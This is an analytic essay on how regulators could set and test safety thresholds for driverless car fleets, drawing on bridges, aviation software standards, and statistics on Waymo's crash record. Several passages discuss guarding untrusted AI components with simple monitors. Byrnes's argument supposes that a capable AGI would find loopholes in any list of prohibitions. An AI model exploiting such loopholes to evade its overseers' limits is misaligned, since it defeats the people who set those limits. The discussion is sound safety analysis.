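Bridge engineers had known about the danger from ships for decades. In May 1980 a cargo ship hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and brought part of it down, and the safety board asked for standards to protect piers. Eleven states and the federal highway agency sponsored research that led to a proposed code. AASHTO published the calculation in 1991, and its main design code for new bridges has included the limit since 1994. AASHTO recommended the same check for older bridges, but neither it nor the highway agency could force owners to do it. By 2024, the Key Bridge's owner had still not checked the bridge.

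In March 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named 68 other older bridges that had no assessment based on recent ship traffic. By November, 13 of the organisations responsible had finished the assessment, according to NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). Eight found that all their bridges were below the limit, and five found at least one above it.

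The defender is right that a safety method can be useful even when its list of failures is incomplete. Bridge engineers added twisting in the wind and collisions with ships to their list, and these additions remain useful because wind and steel will behave the same way next year. But the engineers took 11 years to publish a method for dealing with ships. Ships grew over decades and threatened each bridge separately, whereas a fleet's software can change many times in 11 years, and an update can undo an earlier correction. The regulator would need to discover new failures and act on them much faster than bridge owners did.

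### Assuring the whole system

The *Dali* lost much of its electrical power when a wire came loose. During the ship's construction, someone had fitted a plastic identification sleeve too far along the wire, so it didn't go fully into its connector. The power loss stopped the pumps that cooled the main engine, and the engine shut down automatically because the water pressure was low. The crew had six seconds to cancel the shutdown, in a blackout and with many other alarms sounding.

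That automatic shutdown met the standards in force when the shipyard built the *Dali*, and it worked as intended. But the NTSB found that it endangered the ship, because the crew needed the engine to steer. The shutdown would have passed a test of the engine alone.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known advocate of the view that accidents often arise from interactions between parts, even when every part works as intended. Waymo's school-bus fault arose this way, from an older feature interacting with new predictions.

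In Leveson's approach, engineers begin with the outcomes they want to prevent and look for states of the whole system that could lead to them. They then add controls to keep the system out of those states. For a driverless car, one such state is moving towards a stopped school bus whose red lights are flashing. A separate rule that held the car still whenever it detected the lights could have prevented the violations, whatever the rest of the software predicted.

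Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that developers put too much effort into "safe AI", which means making the learned component itself trustworthy, and too little into the "safe use of AI". They would treat the component as an untrusted black box and surround it with simpler software, called a guard, that checks its behaviour as it runs. Similarly, nuclear plant operators don't need a detailed picture of the reactor core, because a few measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow show whether it is within safe limits.

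A guard restores part of what the bridge method requires because it is a small program that engineers can understand well enough to predict when it will fail. In a car, it might brake whenever an object comes within stopping distance. But the guard has to detect the object, which may itself require AI. Suppose the main system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the guard misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss one pedestrian in 10 million. If the guard misses half of the pedestrians that the main system misses, perhaps because both cameras struggle in low sun, both will miss one in 20,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence and that the benefit of a second system is very hard to quantify.

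Bloomfield and Rushby's approach suits a driverless taxi better than a general-purpose AI agent. A taxi has a definite job, and an outside check can detect many of its dangerous mistakes. They concede that when an agent writes software or conducts research, it is hard to specify what a correct result would be or to check for one.

### How aviation approves software without measuring its failure rate

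Aircraft makers already rely on software whose failure rate nobody can measure in advance. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many. Regulators therefore look mainly at how the company developed the software.

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. The higher the level, the more objectives the developers have to meet. For the most critical software, they have to trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and show that the tests exercise the conditions behind every decision in the program. People other than the developers have to check much of the work. None of these steps produces a measured failure rate.

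This work is *verification*, which checks whether the software does what its requirements specify. Engineers also have to do *validation*, which checks whether those requirements would keep the aircraft safe. They need to describe the conditions in which it will fly, look for hazards, and revisit the requirements whenever they find a new hazard. Regulators consider the software only as part of a particular aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but not software on its own.

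According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to mistakes in the requirements, often because engineers had overlooked or misjudged a hazard. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a fault in a single sensor. The safety analysis had not dealt with that possibility. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and checking the code more carefully against the same requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

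The good record of aircraft software is evidence that the prescribed process works. It doesn't prove that any particular program fails less than once in a billion hours, because nobody has shown how much each step lowers the failure rate. The record also comes from aircraft with backup systems and trained pilots, who can sometimes compensate for a fault.

Learned software has no comparable record, and the process is hard to apply to it. Developers can't trace a requirement such as "stop for a police officer's hand signal" to particular lines of code, because the behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training. A regulator could still require hazard analysis, independent checks and control of every software version. But a developer could do all of these and still not know how the learned part would behave in a new situation.

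### When nobody can write the requirements

Aviation's process begins with a description of what the software has to do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, doubts that anyone could write such a description for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he draws on his years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a solar probe.

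Those engineers knew exactly what their device had to do and the temperatures, vibrations and other conditions it had to work in. They also had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produced large amounts of data as well as a pass or fail result. The engineers could compare that data with the models, and a mismatch could reveal something they had left out.

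A bridge designer can meet these conditions by stating, for example, how far a deck may sway under a given wind and traffic load. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running its later cloud-computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things its owners hadn't thought of. Byrnes concludes that engineers can't yet apply these methods to AGI. He also thinks they will have to find a way, because the first AGI free to act on a large scale will have to behave well without a rehearsal.

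One objection is that developers need only specify what the AI must never do. A reader of the post recommends Leveson's methods for this because they begin with unwanted outcomes. Byrnes replies that a capable system could find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If developers instead want the system to follow the spirit of the list, they have to make it do so reliably, which a longer list won't achieve.

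Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn from small mistakes. Byrnes answers that harmless tests may differ too much from real use. If physicists feared that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, a safe test at a tenth of the power would not show that the large bomb was safe.

His argument depends on how much the conditions of use differ from those of testing. The difference could be enormous for an AGI with broad freedom to act. It is much smaller for a taxi fleet that stays on the streets where the company tested it, and a regulator can keep it small by limiting the operating domain. The argument applies more strongly when the fleet moves to a snowy city or an update replaces much of the driving software.

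### Evidence that has to last

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators introduced it for nuclear power in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term but have left out much of the method.

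In established industries, engineers start a safety case early in development and update it until the system goes out of use. Many AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a model and rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, where test flights are only part of the argument for safety. Much of the rest comes from design decisions meant to prevent accidents, such as building engines to withstand a bird strike.

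The critics acknowledge that the AI researchers also propose monitoring after release, and that some discuss earlier stages of development. One influential framework deliberately covers only release decisions. The criticism is still serious for any adaptive system, because an argument made mostly of test results becomes weaker each time the system changes. A record of careful design would hold up better, but only if the designers understood how their choices affected the system's behaviour, and designers of learned software often don't.

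If even careful developers will leave some risk, which engineers call residual risk, the regulator has to decide when it is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses residual risk for robots that keep learning after release. It argues that designers can never make such a robot's behaviour match human values completely, partly because people disagree about those values and change them over time. A robot can also match them closely overall and still learn one behaviour that nobody would accept.

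They propose three conditions for accepting the remaining risk. First, the harm the robot could do must have credible limits, taking into account how many people it could affect and whether they could recover. Second, the decision must be justifiable to the people who bear the risk, since a small risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on one group. Third, the authorities must be able to revise their assessment.

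The assessment has to remain open to new hazards, as playgrounds show. Designers can limit the height of a fall and put soft material underneath, and parents may reasonably accept the bruises that remain. But as summers have become hotter, children have burned themselves on playground equipment. Like the Key Bridge, the equipment became more dangerous because its surroundings changed, and a check limited to loose bolts and sharp edges would have missed the burn risk.

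The first condition would help the regulator with a fleet whose faults nobody can list, because the regulator can still reduce the possible harm by limiting the number of cars, their speed and where they go. Van Lier and colleagues similarly argue that people live safely with animals because they know roughly what each kind can and cannot do. However, the three conditions don't set a numerical limit on acceptable harm, so a regulator who adopted them would still have to choose one.

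## Choosing the comparison and the number

An absolute threshold is a fixed probability of harm, like the bridge targets. A relative threshold ties the permitted risk to a baseline, such as the crash rate of human drivers. A regulator who chooses a relative threshold must also decide which drivers and roads set the baseline and which kinds of harm count, and these decisions can matter as much as the number.

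### Fixed probabilities in other industries

Several industries have absolute thresholds that a regulator might think of borrowing for driverless cars.

| Where it applies | Event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Any one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| Electronic safety systems in continuous use, under the international standard IEC 61508 | Dangerous failure of a safety function | From 1 in 100,000 per hour (level 1) to 1 in 100 million per hour (level 4) |
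| British nuclear sites: upper limit | Death of a person living nearby | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British nuclear sites: broadly acceptable level | Death of a person living nearby | 1 in 1 million per year |

These figures measure different things, so their size alone doesn't show which is strictest. The aviation threshold covers one failure condition at a time, such as the loss of all flight controls. An aircraft with 100 such conditions could just meet the threshold for each and still have a catastrophic failure every 10 million hours on average. Under IEC 61508, a dangerous failure means that a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, would not work, which may or may not lead to a death. The nuclear figures measure the risk of death directly, but for one person over a year.

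NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people, including pedestrians and cyclists, were killed on American roads that year, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. If the average speed was 30 miles an hour, Americans drove for about 111 billion hours, with one death for every 3 million hours. At an average of 40 miles an hour, the rate would be one death for every 2.3 million hours.

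For the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the yearly risk of dying on the road is about 1 in 9,300, slightly higher than the upper limit for someone living near a British nuclear site. Meeting the lower nuclear figure of 1 in a million would require no more than 340 road deaths a year, less than a hundredth of the present number.

Refusing to license a nuclear plant spares the people nearby any risk from it, but refusing to license a driverless fleet leaves people exposed to the risk from human drivers. If driverless cars replaced all American traffic and were fifty times safer, they would still miss the target of 1 in a million, so enforcing that target would keep the more dangerous human drivers on the road.

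Most proposals for driverless cars therefore use a relative threshold. The best known is positive risk balance, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made prominent in 2017, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). The commission held that licensing automated vehicles could not be justified unless they promised at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving. The German car industry has since taken positive risk balance as its guide.

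A relative threshold moves with its baseline. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025, so a fleet with a constant rate of 1.25 would have been safer than ordinary traffic in 2021 and more dangerous in 2025. From January to March 2026 about 7,770 people died on American roads, 4.3% fewer than a year earlier, according to NHTSA's quarterly *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. A regulator who wants the fleet to keep reducing harm has to update the baseline, even though this changes the standard companies have to meet.

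### Which roads, drivers and cars

NHTSA estimates that the 2025 death rate per 100 million miles ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Koopman and Widen report a fivefold difference within Pennsylvania between the safest type of road, the Turnpike, and the most dangerous, highways outside the Interstate system. A fleet that drove only on the Turnpike could easily beat the state average while driving no better than the people around it. A fair baseline has to cover the same kinds of road, weather and time of day as the fleet.

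The regulator can also leave some drivers out of the baseline. Suppose drunk drivers would cover 1 million of the example fleet's 100 million miles and cause 6 of the 21 serious crashes expected of human drivers. Sober drivers would then cause the other 15 in 99 million miles, or about 15 per 100 million. A fleet with 18 crashes a year would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober one.

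To choose a baseline, the regulator needs to know whose driving the fleet would replace. If the fleet replaced drunk and sober driving in the usual proportions, it would prevent three serious crashes a year, and a regulator who used the sober baseline would lose that benefit. If nearly all the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves sober, the fleet would add about three crashes a year, and the sober baseline would be right.

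The age of the cars matters too, because people often drive old cars without modern safety equipment, while a driverless fleet is usually new. Suppose people in today's mix of cars have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and people in new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80. If a computer driver has 90 crashes over the same distance in those new cars, the company can truthfully claim a 10% improvement on existing traffic, although the new cars are more dangerous with its software than with people driving.

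Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the better brakes offset the worse driving. They cite Noah Goodall's analysis of a feature that drives the car under human supervision. After adjustments, he estimated that early users crashed 11% more often with the feature on than with it off, even though their cars reportedly had a much better record than the American average.

The regulator should compare the fleet with the available alternative. If refusing the fleet would leave people in their old cars, the fleet in the example prevents 10 crashes. If the government could instead get the better brakes into ordinary cars, choosing the fleet would lead to 10 more crashes than that alternative.

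### Which harms count

Companies often want to leave crashes that were not their cars' fault out of the comparison. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake unexpectedly. The other driver would be legally at fault each time, so the fleet could have no at-fault crashes while causing extra injuries. Koopman and Widen would require a fleet to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and all crashes.

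A fleet can also be safer per mile and still increase the total number of deaths. If it caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers but cheap rides increased total travel by 30%, deaths would rise by 4%. Koopman would therefore look at deaths per head of population as well as deaths per mile (*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*).

A reader's comment on his essay points out that the extra trips also benefit the people who make them. The reader adds that a strictly enforced limit of 40 miles an hour on interstate highways would save lives too, but that society would not and should not accept it. The benefit to travelers is a good reason not to count every new trip as a loss, but the argument is much weaker for passengers who would otherwise have made the trip more safely by bus or train.

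### How much safer than people

For the example fleet, the main proposals would allow very different numbers of serious crashes.

| Proposal | Serious crashes allowed per 100 million miles | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 21 | Anything below this reduces harm |
| Four to five times safer | 4.2 to 5.3 | Survey of what people would tolerate |
| Ten times safer on average, and never worse in any operating domain | 2.1 | Human driving is too dangerous to be the standard |
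| A hundred times safer | 0.21 | Allowance for error, or a long-term goal close to aviation |

The case for the first row is that a fleet with 20 crashes a year would already prevent one crash. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have studied a similar rule, which would release driverless cars once they are just 10% safer than human drivers.

The factor of four to five comes from a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu, reported in *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018). They presented 499 residents of Tianjin, China, with different levels of traffic risk, such as one death per so many kilometres driven, and asked how acceptable each was. A random half answered about human-driven cars and the other half about self-driving cars. They derived the factor by comparing the risks the two halves would accept, rather than by asking anyone to name a multiple.

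Liu and colleagues also compared the answers with actual traffic. Half the respondents would accept a risk from self-driving cars of about 1 death a year for every 2 million people, which is 350 times lower than the global road death rate of 17.4 per 100,000 people a year. The researchers proposed that the public would find a hundredfold improvement broadly acceptable and the factor of four to five merely tolerable.

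If the factor of four to five also applies to this measure, half the respondents would accept human driving only if it were 70 to 90 times safer than it is now. Yet people travel by road every day. The survey is therefore better evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard than of how strict that standard should be. The respondents were also a convenience sample from one city, and they answered before most people could ride in a driverless taxi.

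Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation that supports crash victims, proposes the Gain and Guard rule, under which a fleet would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and no worse than them in any single operating domain. Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, argues in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that using human drivers as the standard is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. Commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile, and the group wants the factor of ten to rise to 100 over time.

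Conner thinks a factor of ten is achievable because Waymo claims to be about eight to twelve times safer than human drivers, though he wants independent checks. The lower end of that range would fail his rule, as would the revised Hunter College finding of 87% fewer serious crashes (7.7 times safer). With that record, the example fleet would have 2.7 serious crashes a year against a limit of 2.1. If the regulator refused the fleet, human drivers would have 21 serious crashes over the same distance, about 18 more.

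The group would let a fleet operate under supervision before it met the rule, so the actual loss would depend on the size of those trials. A strict rule might also push the company to improve quickly. But the seat-belt comparison also counts against a high threshold, since a belt that prevents half of all deaths is worth fitting while engineers develop a better one.

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for designing driverless cars to be ten to a hundred times safer than human drivers, as an engineering margin. Before release, nobody knows a fleet's crash rate precisely, and the human baseline varies with place, road and driver. Driverless crashes also attract more publicity, and a single defect could make a company liable for its whole fleet. He suggests that designers aim for 100 times safer, so that if their predictions are too optimistic by a factor of ten,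 the cars will still be ten times safer.

His hundredfold figure is therefore a goal for designers, and a regulator would be misusing it by making it a condition of release. It provides a safety margin, like the gap between a girder's strength and its load. Engineers can calculate that gap from measured variation, but Koopman's factor of ten is a round number that allows for unmeasured uncertainty. Part of the reason for the margin disappears once a fleet has driven far enough to establish its crash rate.

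In his more recent essay, Koopman writes that once a fleet is statistically no worse than comparable human drivers, its release should not wait for further improvement on that measure. He would require it to meet several other conditions, rather than to be safer than those drivers by some multiple.

### Conditions beyond the average

Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. In Koopman's most extreme thought experiment, driverless cars replace all human drivers in the United States, and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every victim is a child on a school crossing, killed by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would call that system acceptable, even though it saves 30,000 lives a year.

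Koopman doesn't expect anything like this to happen. Koopman and Widen quote a more realistic case from Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They call this risk transfer, and they expect the public to reject it, especially if it falls on vulnerable groups such as children, road workers or people with disabilities. Pedestrians may also get no benefit from the rides that endanger them.

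The average can also hide negligent driving. Courts judge what a driver did in the incident itself, so a person who has saved 1,000 lives is still guilty if they kill someone by running a red light. Koopman and Widen would hold the computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible, even if its fleet had halved road deaths.

They also want regulators to examine each kind of dangerous behaviour separately, as California did when it closed its freeways to Waymo because the company's cars had driven into construction zones.

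Checking individual behaviours is not enough either, as another of Koopman's thought experiments shows. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, crashes would probably increase, because young drivers are more dangerous than older ones. But an investigator might find no particular defect to correct, and the problem would show up only in the average crash rate.

Koopman and Widen would therefore require a fleet to meet all of these conditions:

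- a positive risk balance, measured against comparable cars and conditions
- no overall shift of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups
- almost no negligent driving, together with competent defensive driving
- compliance with the industry's own safety standards
- no unreasonable risk from any single behaviour
- fair treatment of the people affected, including openness about crashes and clear responsibility for them

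A very good result on one condition could not make up for failing another. Koopman compares the conditions to air and water, since extra of one doesn't help a person who lacks the other.

The objection is that every added condition gives the regulator another reason to refuse a fleet that would save lives overall. Suppose that of the 21 serious crashes human drivers would have each year, 15 injure people in vehicles and 6 injure pedestrians. The example fleet would have 3 and 7, respectively. It would prevent 11 serious crashes a year overall but add one that injures pedestrians, so under a strict ban on risk transfer the regulator would have to refuse it. Each year of refusal would prevent that one crash but allow 12 more that injure people in vehicles.

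The problem grows with the number of conditions. If a fleet has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is only 36%. A regulator who divides the public into many groups, or traffic into many situations, could therefore refuse most fleets, including some that are safer than human drivers in every category but fail a test by chance.

Koopman accepts that his approach might save somewhat fewer lives at first, but he thinks public acceptance has to start there and that companies can reduce deaths further later. If pedestrian injuries led a city to ban the fleet, the city would lose the benefit of the 11 avoided crashes anyway. But this is a prediction about public opinion, which Koopman supports mainly with thought experiments and news stories about robotaxis. A city could also decide, regardless of public opinion, that pedestrians have a right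 not to be put at greater risk for the benefit of passengers.

The regulator can address the risk to pedestrians without refusing the fleet. If lower speeds near crossings cut the fleet's pedestrian crashes from 7 to 6, the fleet would meet the condition and prevent 12 serious crashes a year. The condition does the most harm when no such remedy exists or when one takes years to develop. A regulator can reduce that harm by setting few conditions and by restricting a fleet that fails one before refusing it.

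### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter baseline than the average driver. The government has to write safety principles that will make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to Nolte and colleagues. The Act also requires the risk of a vehicle breaking traffic rules to be acceptably low. Crash statistics aren't broken down by drivers' care and competence, so someone still has to turn the phrase into a number. When Nolte and colleagues reviewed the Act in early 2025, they knew of no detailed regulations under it.

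UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves but may prompt a human driver to take over. It treats risk as unreasonable if the overall level is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". It accepts that some collisions will still happen, and distinguishes those a competent driver could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles combines an average with a guard. A manufacturer has to show that its system will not increase risk overall compared with manually driven vehicles, and that it will not increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario. The rule is similar to Gain and Guard, except that the average has to match human driving instead of being ten times better. The objection about multiple tests also applies, because a manufacturer that lists more scenarios has more ways to fail.

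The EU has also limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. In return, the parking system has to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. A slow car that can stop within a few metres could plausibly meet that requirement, but no car could meet it on an ordinary road.

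German law contains several safety standards. Nolte and colleagues found one passage that allows a vehicle to be as dangerous as typical local traffic and another that requires tests to show it is safer than human drivers. Other passages, read literally, would forbid any danger to life. A manufacturer could meet one standard and still fail another.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for equipment and crash protection, and they don't need federal approval before release. NHTSA can demand a recall afterwards if it finds an unreasonable risk, which it judges by how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. Koopman and Widen explain that in practice the agency uses this power against particular defects, and that banning a vehicle because of its overall crash rate would be a dramatic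 change. The example fleet could therefore have 30 serious crashes a year, nine more than human drivers would, and probably stay on the road unless a state intervened or someone traced the extra crashes to a defect.

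## Testing whether the evidence shows the number is met

A fleet with no serious crashes may be safe, or it may not have driven far enough to have one. Before relying on a clean record, a regulator needs to know how many miles it would take to expose a dangerous fleet.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has serious crashes at an average rate of r per mile, and each mile carries the same risk whatever happened before. The chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − r. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>, which is very nearly e<sup>−rn</sup> when r is small. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

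e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on an event's rate at about 3/n per mile after n miles without the event. Thirty million miles without a serious crash would put the bound at about one per 10 million miles.

The same formula gives how far a company's fleet must drive without an event to show that it meets a threshold. The last column of the table assumes that the fleet drives 100 million miles a year, and the hourly thresholds assume an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

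| Threshold | Event-free miles needed | Time for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes: no worse than human drivers | 14 million | 7 weeks |
| Serious crashes: four to five times safer | 57 to 71 million | 7 to 9 months |
| Serious crashes: ten times safer | 143 million | 17 months |
| Serious crashes: a hundred times safer | 1.4 billion | 14 years |
| Deaths: no worse than the American average | 273 million | 2.7 years |
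| Deaths: ten times safer | 2.7 billion | 27 years |
| Dangerous failures: IEC 61508, level 4 | 9 billion | 90 years |
| Catastrophic failures: 1 in 1 billion per hour, as for airliners | 90 billion | 900 years |

The regulator in the example did not know whether the fleet would have 5 serious crashes per 100 million miles or 30. If passing a 14.3-million-mile trial requires having no serious crashes, the more dangerous fleet has only a 1.4% chance of passing. But the safer fleet has only a 49% chance, so it would fail about half the time even though it is worth releasing.

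After a crash, a company can still show that its fleet meets the threshold, but it needs more miles. With one crash the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. The regulator should fix the length of the trial in advance, because extending it after every crash gives a dangerous fleet extra chances to pass.

The best-known statement of the problem is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), they found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

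Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. A count that averages 43 has a standard deviation of √43, or about 6.6, so the gap of 11 deaths is 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence. Even then, a fleet that really is 20% safer would fail the test about half the time, because its count could easily come out a little above 43.

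### Waymo's serious crashes

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that, compared with human drivers over the same distance, these cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury (841 fewer).

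The percentage and the difference are enough to calculate both crash counts. If human drivers would have had E serious crashes and Waymo had O, then E − O = 55. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so O/E = 0.0518. Solving these two equations gives E ≈ 58 and O ≈ 3.

Waymo's other figures agree. At its benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, there would be about 57 over 271.3 million miles. The results for individual cities fit one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

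With only three crashes, chance could easily have made the count two or five. The exact 95% interval for the underlying average runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. If the average were 0.62, a fleet would have three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 58 gives a true rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

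If the benchmark is sound, Waymo is clearly safer than human drivers on this measure and passes the test of being four to five times safer. The best estimate is 19 times safer, but the interval extends down to 6.6 times, so the record does not yet establish that Waymo is ten times safer. If the fleet kept crashing at the same rate, it would need about three times its present mileage to establish that.

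For crashes with any injury, the implied counts are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers. These larger counts make the interval much narrower, from 79% to 85% fewer crashes.

The count of three could also rise without another crash. Waymo relies on the police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the severity as unknown until it has the report. Three more serious crashes would lower the estimated improvement from 95% to about 90%.

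### Why the record cannot settle the death rate

Waymo's driverless cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in stopped traffic, and one person and a pet died in the multi-vehicle crash. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcycle ran into the rear left corner of a Waymo that had slowed to turn right. A passing car then struck the fallen rider and drove off, according to Waymo's report to the federal safety agency, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

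The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*) that an SUV appeared to have hit a man who had entered the road, and that he fell into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo says that its car had slowed to about 5 miles an hour and that the man struck its left rear.

Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of these crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Crashes where Waymo was not at fault still belong in the comparison, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. The Dallas crash does not count, however, because it happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas in Waymo's figures. That leaves two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

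For a human baseline, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice, once for each vehicle. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, about six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

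Two fatal crashes give an interval from 0.24 to 7.22, which includes the six expected at the human rate. Waymo's rate of fatal crashes could therefore be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance, so the evidence favours Waymo but narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no fatal crashes.

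To show a tenfold reduction, Waymo would have to reach about 2.9 billion miles without another fatal crash. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 12 years, during which its software would change many times.

The drop in serious crashes doesn't show that deaths fell by as much. If Waymo's count follows its own definition, the fatal collisions in San Francisco and Tempe are two of its three serious crashes. Among human drivers, roughly one serious crash in ten is fatal. Three crashes are far too few to tell whether Waymo's serious crashes are fatal more often than human drivers' or about as often.

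Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles. It points instead to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but they depend on how well the simulation reproduces other people's reactions.

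### How the human benchmark could mislead

Waymo builds its location-adjusted benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of the miles passenger vehicles drive on surface streets in the same counties. The result depends on several choices.

Every collision involving a robotaxi counts against its company, whoever else was involved, so the fair human benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A researcher who used 1.9 as the benchmark would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look 80% more dangerous than them.

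Waymo also corrects for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, raising it by 47%. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark for serious crashes has no such correction, so any under-reporting there makes human drivers look safer than they are.

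Other differences are harder to adjust for. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage estimates are yearly averages and don't show when people drove. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, which might not belong in it, given the previous section's arguments about baselines. In a 25-million-mile study that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

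No comparable figures exist for sober drivers, because nobody records how far drunk people drive. If drunk drivers cause 6 of every 21 serious crashes, as in the earlier example, removing them and their small share of the mileage would cut the benchmark from 58 crashes to about 42. Waymo's three would still be 93% fewer. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the upper end of Waymo's interval to match human drivers.

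### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published a separate comparison in July 2026. Its researchers, Teoh and colleagues, used the reports that companies had filed with the federal agency from July 2021 to December 2024, rather than Waymo's crash counts or benchmark.

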